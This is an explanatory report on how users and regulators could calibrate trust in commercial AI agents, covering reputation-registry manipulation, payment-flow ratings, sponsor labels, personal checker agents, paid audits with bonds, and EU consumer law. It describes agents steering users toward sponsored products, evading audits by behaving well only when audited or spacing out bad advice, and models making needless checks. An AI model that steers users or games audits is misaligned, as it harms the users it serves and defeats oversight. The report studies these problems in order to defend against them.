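Agents can also hire other agents, for example to analyse data, and may have no information about the ones available. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where agents can look each other up and leave feedback. The registries run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, so no single company decides who can join.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

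To rate an agent, a client submits a number and up to two tags that describe what the number measures. The client can link to evidence, such as proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Clients can withdraw a rating but can't delete it. The registry stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but they can open another account and rate it from there.

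Anyone who wants a score from the registry chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the registry returns the average. It doesn't calculate an official score. The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is easy to manipulate with false accounts, and it leaves other services to work out which reviewers to believe. Xiong and colleagues found that those services don't yet exist in the form the standard describes.

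Many of the numbers can't sensibly be averaged, because the standard deliberately lets clients decide what they mean. Some clients rate agents out of 5 and others out of 100. Some enter 1 if an agent is reachable, and others enter its revenue, which reached almost 5,000 on Base. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100. If an agent gets 4 out of 5 from one client, 86 out of 100 from another, and a 1 for being reachable, its average is about 30, which is meaningless.

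An agent's scores can also differ between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores had no detectable correlation.

### What it costs to fake a reputation

Since the registry accepts almost any number, a single rating can move an agent's average to any target. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating that moves the average to τ is:

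(n + 1) × τ − n × m

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Restricting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but wouldn't make manipulation hard. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs only two ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. On each of the three chains, the median agent with ratings on this kind of scale needed just one rating of 100.

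Each rating costs the reviewer only a transaction fee. The median fee was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The median agent with traceable payments on Base had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating there. These sums are tiny, and the study doesn't show that false ratings caused anyone to lose money. But the fee doesn't depend on what an agent sells, so faking a reputation would cost no more for an agent that arranges loans.

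A *Sybil identity* is one of many false accounts that a single party controls. A new account needs money for fees before it can rate anyone, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing each reviewer's first funding back to its source. They grouped the reviewers who shared a source. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. The table shows how many reviewers this method flagged and what happened when the researchers removed their ratings.

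| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Shared funding doesn't prove that reviewers are working together, since one service might fund accounts for many unrelated customers, so the exact share of false accounts is uncertain. But some groups' behavior is hard to explain without coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same contract. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all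 the ratings on that chain.

Flagged reviewers inflated some scores and lowered others. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged reviewers' ratings were removed, the median change was a fall of 11 points on Ethereum, a rise of about 9 on BNB Smart Chain and almost nothing on Base. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, which are the agents a client would be most likely to hire.

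Requiring proof of payment with each rating wouldn't be enough. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a declared proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence. An owner can pay their own agent from a second account and lose only the fees.

### Following the money with Anduin

A fraudster can't easily recover money paid to an honest stranger. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to rate service providers from payment records alone. It starts with the providers a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at which unfamiliar providers those customers pay.

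Each payment link has a limit equal to the amount paid. An unfamiliar provider's rating is the *maximum flow*, the largest amount that could pass from the buyer to that provider without exceeding any limit on the way. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4, and two of the service's other customers have also paid an image service. The amounts come from an example in the paper:

| Link | Limit |
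| --- | --- |
| Buyer to translation service | $4 |
| Translation service to first customer | $8 |
| Translation service to second customer | $1 |
| First customer to image service | $8 |
| Second customer to image service | $1 |

The two customers' links could together carry $9, but everything has to pass through the buyer's own link first, so the image service gets a rating of 4.

Now suppose a fraudster sets up a fake image service and 100 fake customers that each pay it $1,000. The fraudster keeps this money, minus the fees. But the fake customers have no connection to the buyer until they pay the translation service, and the fraudster doesn't get those payments back. If the fake customers pay the translation service $2 in total, the fake image service's rating can't exceed 2, no matter how many fake customers there are.

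This basic version produces many ties because no provider's rating can exceed what the buyer has spent, so Ramji and colleagues designed two variants. One lets each of the other customers use the buyer's $4 link separately, so the image service's rating is 4 + 1 = 5. The other multiplies the limit on the buyer's link by the number of customers who have paid both services, so the link can carry $8 and the rating rises to 8. In both variants, a fake provider's rating still can't exceed what the fraudster has paid to the honest providers that the buyer uses.

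Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on 66 million payments from March to August 2026. Buyers made these payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. The test covered 813 buyers who later paid an established provider they hadn't used before. Each method ranked an average of 381 candidates per buyer.

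| Method | Ranked the buyer's actual next provider first | Cost of ranking a fake provider first for all 813 buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count all of a provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, basic version | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, separate links | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, multiplied link | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The best version of Anduin was about as accurate as counting customers who share a provider with the buyer, but manipulating it cost $8,259, 23 times as much. That is about 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Getting a fake provider into the top ten would cost only $848 if the ranking counted all customers, though that method looks even safer than Anduin. A fraudster could target one rich buyer more easily. Putting a fake provider at the top of the biggest spender's list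 would cost $291, and that buyer had spent $12,612.

Anduin offers much less protection against hidden incentives. Its test measured whether it could predict whom a buyer would pay next, not whether the provider gave good service. Its guarantee also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the fraudster. An agent that steers its users may have thousands of real, satisfied customers, whose payments would raise its rating at no cost to the operator. If the agent is free to users because sellers pay it commissions, Anduin may have no user payments to track.

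New buyers get no ratings from Anduin because they have no payments to start from, and a new provider has no rating until someone tries it. Payment records can also mix up several agents that share an account.

### A cap on what a buyer can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money buyers have at risk with agents they may have misjudged. It gives every trust link between agents a limit in money. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along the links from the buyer to the seller, and that amount of trust is then unavailable until the buyer reports on the service. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they can't have more than $20 at risk with those accounts at any one time, even if the fraudster adds 10,000 more accounts.

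The cap doesn't limit losses over time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. After a good report, the system releases the reserved trust and adds the purchase price to the buyer's direct trust in the seller. A user who was happy with a $900 purchase the agent steered them to would therefore extend another $900 of trust to the agent. If the buyer doesn't notice a problem before the reporting deadline, the system releases the reserved trust, and the seller can cheat again.

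AgentValve may also be too expensive for small purchases. Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a common payment on Ethereum costs between $0.04 and $0.21, but the median payment in Anduin's data was only one cent.

### When the agent behind the name changes

An agent's track record is tied to its name, but the operator can change the model, instructions or sponsor behind that name without telling users. Kireyev's hotel tests showed that even switching to a smaller model from the same family can change what an agent chooses.

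An agent's owner can also change. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else, and the owner can update the registration file it points to. The ratings stay with the identity, so someone who bought a well-rated shopping agent could start steering its users the next day. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative but not worthless.

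The more old ratings an agent has, the harder it is to see a recent change in its overall score. Suppose 90% of an agent's 10,000 ratings are good, but only 70% of new ratings are good after it gains a new sponsor. After another 1,000 ratings, the overall share is still 88%. A score based on only the latest 100 ratings would reveal the drop much sooner, because chance usually moves such a score by only about 3 percentage points. But 100 ratings couldn't reliably reveal a drop from 90% to 85%. And if users were just as satisfied after the sponsor arrived, the ratings wouldn't reveal that anything had changed.

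Using only recent data also throws away useful information. Ramji and colleagues gave Anduin between 15 and 90 days of payments. Its best version ranked the buyer's next provider first in 12.9% of cases with 15 days, 24.7% with 30 days and 22.8% with 90 days. They attribute the lower figure at 90 days to the larger number of candidates, so the test doesn't show how quickly payment records go out of date.

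Wiping an agent's record whenever its operator updates the agent would let operators escape a bad record by releasing a trivial update. It would also give operators with good records a reason to put off real improvements.

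## Designs that would help users calibrate their trust

A user who can't tell whether an agent is steering them usually doesn't know who gains from a recommendation, what the alternatives were, or how they would have turned out. A useful design has to supply one of those facts or make steering less profitable. Many proposals would do this in theory, but researchers have tested very few of them on people using sponsored agents.

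### A label the model can't drop

When an agent gets its products from an outside tool, a "Sponsored" label is just part of the text the model reads, and the model may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose sending the label separately. Each paid item in a tool's result would carry these fields:

- a flag that marks it as sponsored
- the advertiser
- the reason the server selected it
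- the commercial relationship, such as an affiliate commission
- the real destination of its link

The app would show these fields next to the item, whatever the model wrote. Existing ad blockers can't do this job. EasyList, a widely used list for blocking web ads, matched only 4.5% of the ad links in the study, because many of those links start on the tool operator's own site or lead straight to a shop.

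An operator could leave the fields blank or enter false information. The app could catch some of these cases by comparing the label with the link, since 41.7% of the ad links contained a visible affiliate code. It would learn much less from a link that redirects through the operator's own site.

Nobody appears to have tested the proposal on users, and the evidence on ordinary labels is discouraging. In the book experiment, a label and a warning together made no clear difference to how many people chose sponsored books. But software can also read these labels, and may use them better than people do. In an earlier example, three errors favouring the sponsor's brand were four times as strong as evidence of steering when the sponsor was known. A program can keep count of such errors for years, which few shoppers will do.

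The label can't cover every kind of influence. Qiu and Mei distinguish between promoting a product, framing information, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping the user's preferences over time. A label works best for product promotion because it can be attached to a specific item. If an agent tells someone with a broken washing machine that repairs are rarely worthwhile, it hasn't promoted a particular product, but every seller that pays it may benefit.

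### Comparing before recommending

A neutral comparison shows users the options an agent left out. In the flight tests, asking ten open-weight models for a neutral comparison and then for the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the share of sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1%. People also recognised brand promotion easily when they saw a neutral answer beside it.

An app could, by default, show a comparison of the options, ask the user for a provisional choice, and only then reveal the agent's recommendation. The user would then know whether the advice had changed their mind, which is otherwise hard to judge. No published study appears to have tested this design with shoppers and a sponsored agent.

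Whoever picks the columns in a comparison can bias it towards a product, for example by including the length of the warranty but leaving out its price. The list of options should come from a source that doesn't charge sellers for inclusion, and it should include some that earn nobody a commission, such as repairing the old machine. The app should also shuffle the options, since some small models almost always choose whichever comes first.

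### Finding out how the alternatives did

In the experiments with an AI that was always right or always wrong, participants learned from its record only when they got feedback. Shoppers could get feedback from a later report on how well their purchase and a few alternatives had lasted. At the rates assumed earlier, if shoppers could check every purchase instead of one in four, they would need about 26 purchases to recognise a loyal agent instead of about 103.

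The alternatives matter most when an agent sells people more than they need, because someone whose $900 washing machine works well has no reason to complain. Suppose a report shows that 4% of these machines have needed a repair, compared with 6% of a similar $600 model. If a repair costs $200, the lower risk saves the buyer an average of $4, for which they paid an extra $300. The report should use figures from many buyers, because one machine's repair record is weak evidence about either model.

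Reports could also help loyal agents that users dropped after one unlucky result. Feedback on rejected options made people less cynical in the experiment on trust between strangers, but nobody seems to have tested such reports for advice from AI agents.

The agent shouldn't choose the alternatives its advice is compared with, since it could pick bad ones to make that advice look good. A consumer organisation or the user's own software could choose them at the time of purchase, before anyone knows the results. The delay in learning those results is harder to fix. A washing machine's faults may take years to appear, and by then the operator may have replaced the agent.

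### A private log of advice

A log could record, for each decision, what every agent recommended, who stood to earn money from each option, what the user chose, and how that choice turned out. Software could fill in most of this from labels and outcome reports.

The log's main advantage is that it can separate purchases that involve a commission from those that don't. In the invented example of 100 purchases, the agent's advice was right 88% of the time without a commission and 40% of the time with one. After ten purchases of each kind, the log would typically show nine right answers without a commission and four with one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 3% of the time. A user relying on memory might recall only that the agent was right 13 times out of 20.

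The log has to stay private because it would show what people buy, borrow and worry about, and an operator that could read it would learn which purchases the user never checks. A private log also avoids the fake reviews that spoil public ratings, but one household's entries build up slowly. Households could pool their counts of good and bad outcomes, although fake households could then join the pool. This design is untested too.

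### A personal agent that checks the others

Most people won't read labels or keep a log, so a personal agent would have to do it for them. It could question several shopping agents, compare their answers, and decide when advice needs checking. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models do that last task.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners, such as two advisers who suggest different shipping routes. The model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do something else. Chu and Huang specified the costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. It is the one with the lowest expected total cost:

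cost of an action = expected cost now + expected cost of the best later decisions, given what the action reveals

The seven models made the best choice in 80.9% to 99.0% of decisions, averaged over 74 task designs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, getting all three decisions right in 96.9% of the 324 scenarios, compared with 56.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B.

Six of the models paid for too many checks. Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth the cost, and Gemini 3.8 Flash checked in 26. In one of these scenarios, a check cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046. More than half of the needless checks had no value because no result could have improved the later decisions.

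Some models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In the shipping example, reserving both advisers' routes cost slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860), but a model that reserved both would learn only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the expected cost of all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Across 15 such scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol always made the choice that was better in the long run, Claude Sonnet 5 did so once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A personal agent with the same weakness might blend five agents' advice every time and never find out which of them is loyal.

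Better statistics alone may not fix this. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

The other study, *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), measured trust by how much a model spends on checking. In its game, four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows how to solve one part and can pay a coin to check another. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but if nobody submits one, a random agent dies. The tested model played three of the agents, and the fourth followed a script. The table shows how many checks each model made per game with no memory of earlier games, and with memory of a partner that had always been right.

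| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with a reliable partner | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents checked constantly, yet in games where the partner sometimes failed, they survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Of the Gemini agents' deaths in those games, 99% happened because nobody submitted a password.

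The timing of failures also affected suspicion. When the scripted partner failed twice in a row at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that partner's part of the password. When the two failures were further apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the share it would have aimed there if it had spread its checks evenly. A steering agent might attract less suspicion by spacing out its bad advice. It could also behave well until the personal agent relaxed its checks, like the disloyal adviser in Sobel's model. One simple precaution is to check a few purchases at random, however good an agent's record is.

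Neither study shows that models can identify an agent with a hidden sponsor. In Chen's study, the partner made scripted arithmetic mistakes, and each model played only five series of games with the reliable partner. In Chu and Huang's study, the models knew the rules that governed their partners' performance, which a shopper's agent wouldn't know. Chu and Huang also cite earlier work in which models took speakers' motives into account in controlled tasks, but did so less consistently with realistic advertising.

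### Who pays the checker

A personal agent that earns commissions has a conflict of interest, so its advice needs checking too. A subscription avoids that conflict, but at $20 a month it costs $240 a year. If the agent saves a household from one unnecessary $300 upgrade every two years, it saves $150 a year, so the household would need other reasons to subscribe. A consumer organisation could spread the cost over many members, or sell single checks to people about to make a large purchase.

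An agent that keeps a share of what it saves the user has a reason to exaggerate the savings, perhaps by comparing every price with an inflated one. If it is paid for each check instead, it gains from making needless checks, which many models already do without being paid. A flat fee gives it the least reason to mislead the user, but also little reason to work hard.

Users could test for a lazy checker by occasionally showing it a recommendation they already know is bad. A checker that catches 90% of bad recommendations would miss two in a row only 1% of the time, if its errors are independent.

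The checker should also use a different model and different product data from the agents it checks, or it may repeat their mistakes. It needs some information the agents can't predict. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser that knew what the user's personal AI would recommend could exaggerate enough to cancel out that recommendation.

### Changing what operators gain

Personal agents can help users respond to steering, but other designs aim to make operators steer less. The simplest is to pay the operator the same amount whatever the user chooses. With a 5% commission, an operator earns $30 from a $600 washing machine and $45 from a $900 one, so it gains $15 by moving the user to the more expensive machine. A flat fee of $35 per sale removes that gain, but the operator still earns nothing if the user repairs the old machine. Charging for each consultation instead would also remove the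 incentive to discourage repairs.

Equal pay whatever the agent recommends has better theoretical support than most of these designs, since it removes the motive for cheating in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. It is less clear how well this would work for AI agents. An agent can favour famous brands without any payment, and an operator could give up commissions but keep promoting its own products. A rule on pay would also have to cover the operator's margins on those products.

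If an agent's pay does depend on the choice, users should at least find out when that pay changes. That requires a permanent identity for each agent, so that its operator can't escape a bad record by renaming the agent. Suppose a user's records put the odds that an agent is loyal at 105 to 1. The user then learns from a notice that the agent has started earning commissions, and thinks half of such agents begin to steer. The odds fall to about even. If the agent does steer, the user needs about 20 more outcomes to be fairly sure of it, compared with about 50 for someone who never heard about the change.

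Operators should notify users only when an agent's owner, pay, underlying model or instructions about sponsors change, because a notice for every software update would be much less informative. This proposal is also untested, and it depends on operators telling the truth.

Paired-run audits would give operators a reason to behave well and give users the baseline they lack. The audits should happen at random times and use cases that look like ordinary requests, or operators could behave well only when audited. Researchers have tried paired runs on simulated travel sales, but not yet on a company's deployed shopping agent.

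An audit deters steering only if failing it is expensive. One way to ensure this is a *bond*, which is money that the operator deposits in advance and forfeits if an auditor finds steering. Suppose steering earns $15 on each of 1,000 choices, and the chance of getting caught is 0.2. An auditor could achieve that by auditing a quarter of operators and detecting steering in 80% of the audits where it exists. To deter an operator that cares only about its average profit, the forfeit F must satisfy:

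0.2 × F > 1,000 × $15

F > $75,000

(This assumes that the operator keeps the $15,000 when it gets caught. If it also has to pay that back, the forfeit must exceed $60,000.)

The operator could respond by steering less. Suppose it steers on only 500 choices, which gains it $7,500 and lowers its chance of getting caught to 0.05. The expected loss from a $75,000 bond is then only $3,750, so this milder steering is profitable, and deterring it takes a bond of more than $150,000. The auditor therefore can't set the bond by considering only the worst possible behaviour.

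Some audits will also be wrong. If 2% of audits of loyal agents wrongly find steering, a $75,000 bond costs a loyal operator an average of $375 per 1,000 choices. Requiring a second failed audit would cut the false alarm rate to 0.04%, if the errors are independent. But it would also lower the chance of catching a steering operator from 0.2 to 0.16, so the bond would have to exceed $93,750.

A money-back guarantee works only if the user notices the bad advice, but a company can lose a bond whenever an auditor detects steering, even if every customer is satisfied. A bond is also easier to collect than a fine from a small company that may go bankrupt. Bashir and colleagues' model supports the principle behind bonds, since people in it could safely stop checking only when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeded the cost of safety. There is no evidence yet from bonds on real AI agents.

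### What the law requires

US and EU law already require companies to disclose advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues summarise the two main rules. The US Federal Trade Commission requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous. Under Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users must be able to tell that something is an ad, who is behind it and why they are seeing it.

Both rules assume that the user sees the ad next to its label, which isn't guaranteed when a model rewrites the text before the user reads it. Article 26 also applies only to online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public, so it may not cover an agent that answers one person privately.

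The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices applies more broadly, to any company that targets EU consumers, and it prohibits misleading omissions. A hidden commission could count as one if knowing about it would have changed the customer's decision. The directive also bans undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results, though it isn't obvious that a single recommendation by an agent counts as a search result.

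The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace that directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It isn't law yet. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council still had to take positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

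Articles 26 and 27 of the proposal deal with agents that buy things. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that users would have to choose one of three settings when they first use such an agent:

- approve every contract
- approve only certain contracts, for example those above a maximum price
- let the agent make contracts without asking

An agent that asks for approval would have to state the price and the seller's identity. This gives users control over spending but doesn't show them the alternatives. Someone can approve a $900 washing machine without knowing that a $600 one would have done just as well.

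The proposal also includes a duty to inform users, which is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents" and so addresses hidden incentives more directly. But disclosure has a weak record in experiments, so the effect would depend heavily on what the agent must disclose and when. Christoph Busch, a legal scholar whose work the Commission drew on, had called for explicit rules on agents more than a year before the proposal (MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

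The bond calculation also applies to fines. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that are widespread in the EU. If it caught one steering company in five and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be 1.2% of turnover. Steering that added more than that to a company's profits would still be profitable, unless the company also lost customers. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Digitalregeln* that the proposal's success depends on consistent enforcement.

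A legal *duty of loyalty* would go further than any of these disclosure rules. The operator would have to put the user's interests ahead of its own, and disclosing a conflict wouldn't be enough. US investment advisers already owe their clients such a duty. It would suit a personal agent that reads someone's email and spends their money, because the user reasonably expects it to act in their interest. It fits a retailer's agent less well, since few shoppers expect a shop to recommend its competitors. A narrower duty might work there, such as a duty not to recommend a warranty that is poor value according to the retailer's own repair data.

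How a duty of loyalty would affect AI agents is unknown. Courts would still need evidence of disloyalty, which logs and paired audits could help provide. Operators couldn't meet the duty just by adding a sentence to the system prompt, since GPT-5.1 often failed to follow such an instruction in the flight tests.

### Cost, fatigue and free agents

If most products come with a commission, most will carry a label, and people will stop reading the labels. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes a similar objection to another part of the EU proposal, which would mainly require companies to let users turn off addictive features. Such settings leave the work to users, as cookie banners did, and the annoyance can become an argument for weakening the law. The Commission had considered turning addictive features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because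 it might disrupt business models.

A personal agent could reduce label fatigue by warning the user only when another agent recommends something that earns that agent's operator more than an option that suits the user equally well. Researchers would need to test whether people notice these rarer warnings and act on them.

Another objection is that advertising pays for agents that many people couldn't otherwise afford. In August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in roughly a dollar a year per weekly user, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240. For someone who can't pay that, a good free assistant with labelled ads below its answers is probably much better than none. This is a strong reason not to ban all advertising, but a weaker reason to let sponsors influence the answers.

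Checkers that charge a subscription would also mainly protect people with money. Others might still benefit, because an operator that can't tell who is checking has to behave well towards everyone. But an agent may be able to tell which users have a checker. Wu and colleagues' models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed rich, so they could presumably treat users with a checker differently too. Public audits would protect people who can't afford a checker.

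Bonds could keep new companies out of the market. At 8% interest, tying up $75,000 costs $6,000 a year. An operator that handles 1,000 choices a year and is audited annually would pay $6 a choice, while one that handles 1,000 a month and is audited monthly would pay 50 cents. Large companies could afford either amount more easily than a start-up could, even if the start-up were more loyal. Regulators could reduce the bond for new operators by limiting them to fewer choices between audits. With the same gain per choice and chance of detection, 100 choices would need a bond of just over $7,500. An insurer could also provide the bond for a fee, and would then have a reason to inspect the operator.

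### One purchase from start to finish

These designs would work best together, because each supplies something the others need. Suppose the user with the broken washing machine subscribes to a personal agent and has told it to ask before spending more than $100. The agent first checks whether the old machine is worth repairing. A repair would cost $250 and keep the machine running for about two more years, or $125 a year. A new $600 machine that lasts ten years costs $60 a year, so the user decides to replace the old one.

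The personal agent then asks the general assistant, the retailer's agent and the bank's agent for advice, without telling any of them about the others. It builds a comparison from independent product data and shows it to the user in random order, without the last two columns of this table. The figures are invented and assume that a repair costs $200.

| Option | Total price | Chance of paying for a repair within five years | Price plus average repair cost | Who recommended it | Label |
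| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-priced machine | $600 | 12% | $624 | General assistant | No payment declared |
| Own-brand machine with five-year warranty | $900 | 0% | $900 | Retailer's agent | Retailer's own product |
| Better machine with twelve-month loan | $900 | 8% | $916 | Bank's agent | Bank earns interest |

The user leans towards the mid-priced machine, and the app now reveals the last two columns. The retailer's agent argues for the warranty, but it saves the buyer only $24 in repairs on average. The own-brand machine is also quieter. If the user thought the quiet was worth the other $276, the own-brand machine would be a good choice, whatever the retailer earns. This user doesn't mind the noise and buys the mid-priced machine.

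The personal agent logs all three recommendations and picks the two rejected machines for a later report. Two years later, the report shows that 4% of the mid-priced machines and 3% of the own-brand ones have broken down. The log contains one case where the retailer's agent favoured the retailer's brand at the user's expense. One case isn't enough to call that agent disloyal, so the personal agent keeps asking it for advice but checks its recommendations more often when the retailer's own products are among the options.

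Meanwhile, an auditor picks the retailer at random for a paired-run audit and finds that the retailer's margins make its agent recommend the own-brand machine more often. A second audit finds the same pattern, so the retailer forfeits its bond. The auditor sends a notice under the agent's permanent identity, and the user's personal agent lowers its trust in the retailer's advice before the next purchase.
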